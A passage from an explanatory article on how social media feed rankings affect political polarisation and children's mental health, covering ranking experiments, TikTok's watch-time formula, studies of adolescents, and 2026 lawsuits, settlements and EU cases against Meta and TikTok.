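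In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The more values they adjusted, the harder it became to recognise the feed, though this effect levelled off. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared 188 of the new feeds with X's order using *Kendall's τ*, which is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.06, which means the two rankings put about 53 of every 100 pairs in the same order, compared with about 50 for two random rankings.

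These tests show that users can see the controls' effect, but not that people would keep using such a feed, since participants only compared short samples, or that it would change their attitudes. The system also only rearranged posts that X's algorithm had already selected for "For You", so a user who wanted more posts expressing humility was limited to those in that selection.

### Why the results differ

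Four of the experiments measured people's own feelings about the parties.

| Study | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the parties | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | No detectable change | Much less time |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on or off | Seven weeks | No detectable change | More use when switched on, no significant change when switched off |
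| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down on X | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit | Up to six months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, slightly more on X |

Much of the difference probably arises because a chronological feed still contains the hostile posts of every account a person follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down regardless of who had written them. Replacing a whole ranking also changes many things at once, and not always in the same direction. Without the ranking, Facebook users saw more political content, while X users saw less. There is therefore no reason to expect switching off the algorithm to have the same effect on every platform.

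Gauthier and colleagues estimated that the effect on partisanship and polarisation was close to zero, with a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations either way. They could therefore have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and feelings about parties are too fixed to shift in a few weeks, unlike opinions about a current investigation or a war. This explains their own results well but is hard to reconcile with those of Piccardi and colleagues, whose experiment changed feelings about the other party in seven days.

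Piccardi and colleagues made people feel colder toward the other side by raising their exposure to hostile posts by 23%. X's own ranking seems to have changed content by a similar amount in early 2023. Milli and colleagues found that it raised the share of political tweets attacking the other side by about a fifth. Yet people who switched that ranking on a few months later became no more hostile in seven weeks. The extra entertainment in the ranked feed may have offset the hostility, or Piccardi's and Milli's definitions of hostile posts may differ too much to compare, but nobody has tested either explanation.

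Longer experiments also don't reliably find larger effects. The one-week study found a bigger improvement than the six-month study, and the three-month study found none. This weakens the argument that Guess and colleagues stopped too soon. However, Stray and colleagues' extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so their participants still saw many posts in the usual order.

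Germano and colleagues object that the Facebook experiments altered only some users' feeds, which cannot reproduce the effects of changing a whole platform. This objection applies to all of these studies. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a similar argument about such trials in general, because users influence each other. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking for everyone would have a larger benefit than their own experiment did, since less polarised people share less polarising posts and politicians would gain less from attacks. That is plausible, because political parties said they had adapted to Facebook's point system. But people who want an audience would also adapt to the new ranking, and some would presumably learn to write attacks that a classifier mislabels as compassionate.

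## Feeds that maximise viewing time among children and teenagers

The experiments on Facebook, X and Bluesky studied adults. Many children now spend hours a day on short-video feeds such as TikTok's, which depend much less on whom a user follows. A European Commission spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok (*Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026*, 2026).

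An app can hold a child's attention through the ranking system that selects the next video. It can also do so through features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications, which make it easy to continue or hard to stay away, whatever the videos are about. Much of the evidence concerns only one of these two methods, though critics often blame both at once.

### How a feed learns from watch time

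A short-video app fills the screen with one video at a time, so it can record exactly how long the user watched before swiping. She doesn't have to like or click on anything. In *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), a New York Times column, Ben Smith published a simplified formula from an internal TikTok document:

score = P(like) · V(like) + P(comment) · V(comment) + E(playtime) · V(playtime) + P(play) · V(play).

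This is the same kind of weighted sum Facebook uses, with each V as a weight and predicted viewing time, E(playtime), added. According to the document, TikTok optimised for time spent on the app and for whether users came back.

Suppose a girl watches ordinary videos for 10 seconds on average and sad ones for 20. The app gives each topic a share of the next batch equal to its share of her viewing time in the last one. If 5% of the first batch is sad, sad videos take up 2 × 5 ÷ (2 × 5 + 95) = 9.5% of her viewing time and therefore 9.5% of the second batch. The table also shows what happens if she presses a "not interested" button that cuts the weight of sad videos by a quarter each time, and if she watches them for only 11 seconds.

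| Batch | Watches sad videos twice as long | Twice as long, but presses "not interested" | Watches them 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 4 | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| 6 | 63% | 29% | 8% |

Real systems make a prediction for each video and add some variety, so their feeds won't match these numbers. But the example shows how a feed can fill with sad videos although the girl never asked for one. The system can't tell from viewing time why she kept watching. She may have enjoyed the video, worried about the person in it, or compared her body with theirs. The problem of inconsistent preferences arises here too, and a young user has had less practice at resisting an impulse.

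The second column resembles what the Commission believes happens on TikTok. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's preliminary view that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something.

### Accounts that pose as teenagers

Outsiders can rarely see a child's feed, so campaign groups have opened accounts with a false age and recorded what TikTok recommended. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate set up eight accounts for fictitious 13-year-olds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The researchers paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health during the first half hour. TikTok recommended another such video every 39 seconds on average, and one account received content about suicide within three minutes. The researchers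 didn't separate harmful videos from helpful ones, such as those about recovery, in their count.

TikTok objected that the accounts did not watch the way real people do. The objection is partly valid, because a real teenager has other interests and doesn't stop at every sad video. In the worked example, the share of sad videos after six batches is 63% if she watches them twice as long and only 8% if she watches them 10% longer.

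Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) used a stronger design, with a comparison group. Its partners ran automated TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States, only some of which showed an interest in mental health. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to those accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the amount shown to the others. When researchers rewatched such videos by hand, similar videos made up more than half of the feed within 3 to 20 minutes. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes this and a second Amnesty study as evidence that the feed draws children into "rabbit holes" of depressive and suicidal content.

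Both groups of accounts used the same app, so autoplay and endless scrolling can't explain the difference between their feeds. This is good evidence that the ranking responds to what an account watches. The tests do not show how many real teenagers receive feeds like these, or how the videos affect them.

### What the companies' documents disclosed

Lawsuits have made some internal research public. In October 2024, badly redacted court papers from Kentucky's case against TikTok exposed passages that Allyn, Goodman and Kerr reported for NPR in *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024). TikTok had calculated that a user was likely to form a habit after watching 260 videos. Since a video can be as short as eight seconds, the state worked out that this could take less than 35 minutes.

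The papers also described a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after an hour. In TikTok's own test, average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107. This is strong evidence that the prompt hardly worked, but the test did not measure the effects of the ranking. In a passage about the ranking, a TikTok employee who followed accounts devoted to sadness reported that the feed took 20 minutes to turn negative. TikTok replied that the state had picked misleading quotations and taken old documents out of context.

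In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings about a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and the plaintiffs accused it of burying the result. The company said it had stopped because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so some may have felt better because they expected to. They also gave up all of Facebook, so any effect could have come from losing the ranking, the notifications or the contact with other people.

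Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a federal jury in August 2026 that the company had "no goals, no metrics" for finding and checking suspected users under 13, according to Boston 25 News' *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*.

### Does social media harm adolescents' mental health?

Teenagers' mental health has worsened in many places as social media has spread. In Rhode Island, 35.9% of high school students reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in 2023, up from 25.8% in 2013. The state cited these figures when it sued TikTok in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Faces New Child Safety Lawsuit Over Allegedly Addictive Features* (2026) points out that the figures do not establish that TikTok caused the increase.

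Studies that follow the same children over time give better evidence. In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), Jason Nagata and colleagues used yearly data on nearly 12,000 American children who were nine or ten at the start. When a child's social media use rose above the child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but higher depressive symptoms did not predict more use a year later. This counts against the common objection that unhappy children simply go online more.

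Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester reached the opposite conclusion in a study that the university announced in January 2026. They followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that more time on social media led to more anxiety or depression the following year.

The two studies differ in age group, country and questionnaire, and any of these might explain the disagreement. Both also relied on children's own estimates of their total time, which counts an hour of messages from friends the same as an hour of videos about dieting. If one is good for a child and the other bad, the average effect could be close to zero.

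Experiments avoid the problem of unhappy people choosing to go online, but the largest ones have studied adults. As part of the 2020 election project with Meta, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). Leaving Instagram for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.041 standard deviations, compared with leaving for one week. That would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 up by less than two places. Women under 25 seemed to account for most of the effect, though the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

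So the average effect is probably small, and among younger teenagers even its direction is disputed. But a small average effect can include serious harm to a few people. If Instagram made 4% of its users worse off by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the other 96%, the average effect would be 0.04 standard deviations, about what the experiment found.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. She had sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

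In March, after five weeks, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had both been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers focused on endless scrolling and autoplay to get around Section 230, which shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. Because the case was largely not about how the feed ranked posts, the verdict is poor evidence that a recommendation algorithm harmed her.

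Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." YouTube argued that it is not a social media platform. Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied both companies a new trial in June, and both filed notices of appeal in July. WTOP News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026) says the companies' detailed arguments would come in later filings.

This was meant to be the first of several test cases that would guide thousands of others, but the next ones ended without a verdict. In the second case, three of the companies settled and the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta. Two more teenagers settled with all four companies, with Snap settling last, two days before opening statements in November. The first school district chosen for trial also settled, according to Reuters' *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The Straits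 Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. It also leaves the first woman's case as the only one in this series with a jury verdict.

### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico sued Meta, accusing it of misleading the public about the risks its platforms posed to children, including sexual exploitation. On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act (KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026)). According to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*, the jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, a total of $375 million.

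Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta's platforms were a *public nuisance*, a claim that states more often bring over problems such as pollution. In August he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, including $420 million for treatment. He compared the platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its site, because the costs fall on schools, hospitals and the police as well as on users.

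*Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that the order also requires monthly limits on teenagers' use, fewer notifications and tighter controls on contact with adults. Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to clean water, and that young people in the state also use other platforms. It said it would appeal against the jury's verdict and the judge's ruling.

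The judge did not order any change to the algorithm. He cited Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech, and said they also prevented him from restricting endless scrolling and autoplay, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles case, in which the lawyers chose those features because they seemed to fall outside Section 230. If the appeal courts agree with the New Mexico judge on this point, the Los Angeles verdict could be overturned.

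Neither jury had to decide how social media affects the average teenager. A company can break a consumer law by making misleading claims about a product that harms few people, and a negligent design can injure one user while leaving most others unharmed. A product could also make many children slightly unhappier without its maker having broken any law. The verdicts are evidence about how the companies behaved, so someone can accept both and still doubt that social media caused the rise in teenage depression.

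### Meta's settlement with the states

In the largest case, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland in August 2026, accusing it of designing features that addict children and hiding the risks. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that less than ten days later, before a jury could decide the case, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing.

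Meta's settlement with US states is worth up to $18 billion. About $12.7 billion is guaranteed over ten years, and the rest depends on whether other large platforms adopt similar protections, according to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*. Florida did not join, and its attorney general called the payments "peanuts" (Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has since approved the agreement, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

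| Change for users under 18 | Setting |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined | On, unless a parent allows more |
| No feeds from midnight to 6 a.m. | On, unless a parent turns it off |
| Most notifications silenced at night and during school hours | On |
| Counts of likes hidden | On |
| No autoplay | Optional |
| Chronological feed in place of personalised ranking | Optional |

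The strictest measures limit how long teenagers watch, and the ranking changes only if a teenager or parent asks. The TikTok test suggests that reminders alone have little effect, so a limit that only a parent can lift should have a larger one. But a girl whose feed is full of videos about dieting can still watch two hours of them. Béjar compared the limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day. The settlement also requires Meta to keep strengthening its restrictions on content about eating disorders, suicide and self-harm, which should help if Meta's filters recognise such videos.

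The time limit and the night-time block last five years, or ten if other platforms join. An independent auditor will check whether the measures work. If the auditor publishes the results, they could show what happens to teenagers when their viewing time falls but the ranking stays the same. No large study has yet tested this.

TikTok also reached a smaller settlement in September, agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and add safety features for teenagers, according to ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026).

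### The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

European regulators have directly targeted how feeds are ranked. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission can therefore act against a company for a poor risk assessment without proving that the app made a particular child ill.

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and has published two preliminary findings on how the app holds users' attention, and another, in July 2026, on the privacy of children's accounts. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) covers endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the recommender system together. In it, the Commission says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night, and that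 its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out endless scrolling and introduce effective breaks.

The second finding, on 6 November, concerns only the ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time as a signal. This would be a much larger change than any in Meta's American settlement.

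The investigators examined TikTok's risk assessments and internal documents and interviewed psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in recommender systems, according to Clubic's *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*. They had better access than any outside tester, but their findings are only the investigators' case until TikTok has answered them. The company called the February finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It said the November finding distorted how the platform works, and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok's owner up to 6% of the owner's worldwide annual turnover.

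The Commission opened a similar case against Meta in May 2024, over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children and lead them into rabbit holes.

### Why a child's clicks are not consent

Few people accept the argument that clicks are choices when the user is 12. The law doesn't let children sign most contracts or buy cigarettes, however much they want to, because they are worse than adults at foreseeing harm and resisting impulses. A child's viewing time is even weaker evidence of consent than a click, because she can keep watching without deciding anything.

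California has written this view into law. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before showing a child a feed based on the child's past behaviour. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, is challenging the law as unconstitutional. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the law could take effect while the challenge continues (Batt and Dinçer, 2025, *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*).

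Protecting children also has drawbacks. The companies say their apps give young people a safe place to express themselves, and a lonely 16-year-old may find help in a personalised feed that he would not ask a parent to switch on. The case for overriding a child's choices is weaker at 17 than at 13, but the time limits in Meta's settlement are the same at both ages.

The Commission's remedy also doesn't fully solve the problem. A feed that followed explicit preferences would help a girl who presses "not interested" but keeps getting videos about dieting. But a girl with an eating disorder may ask for those videos, and the feed would then supply them.
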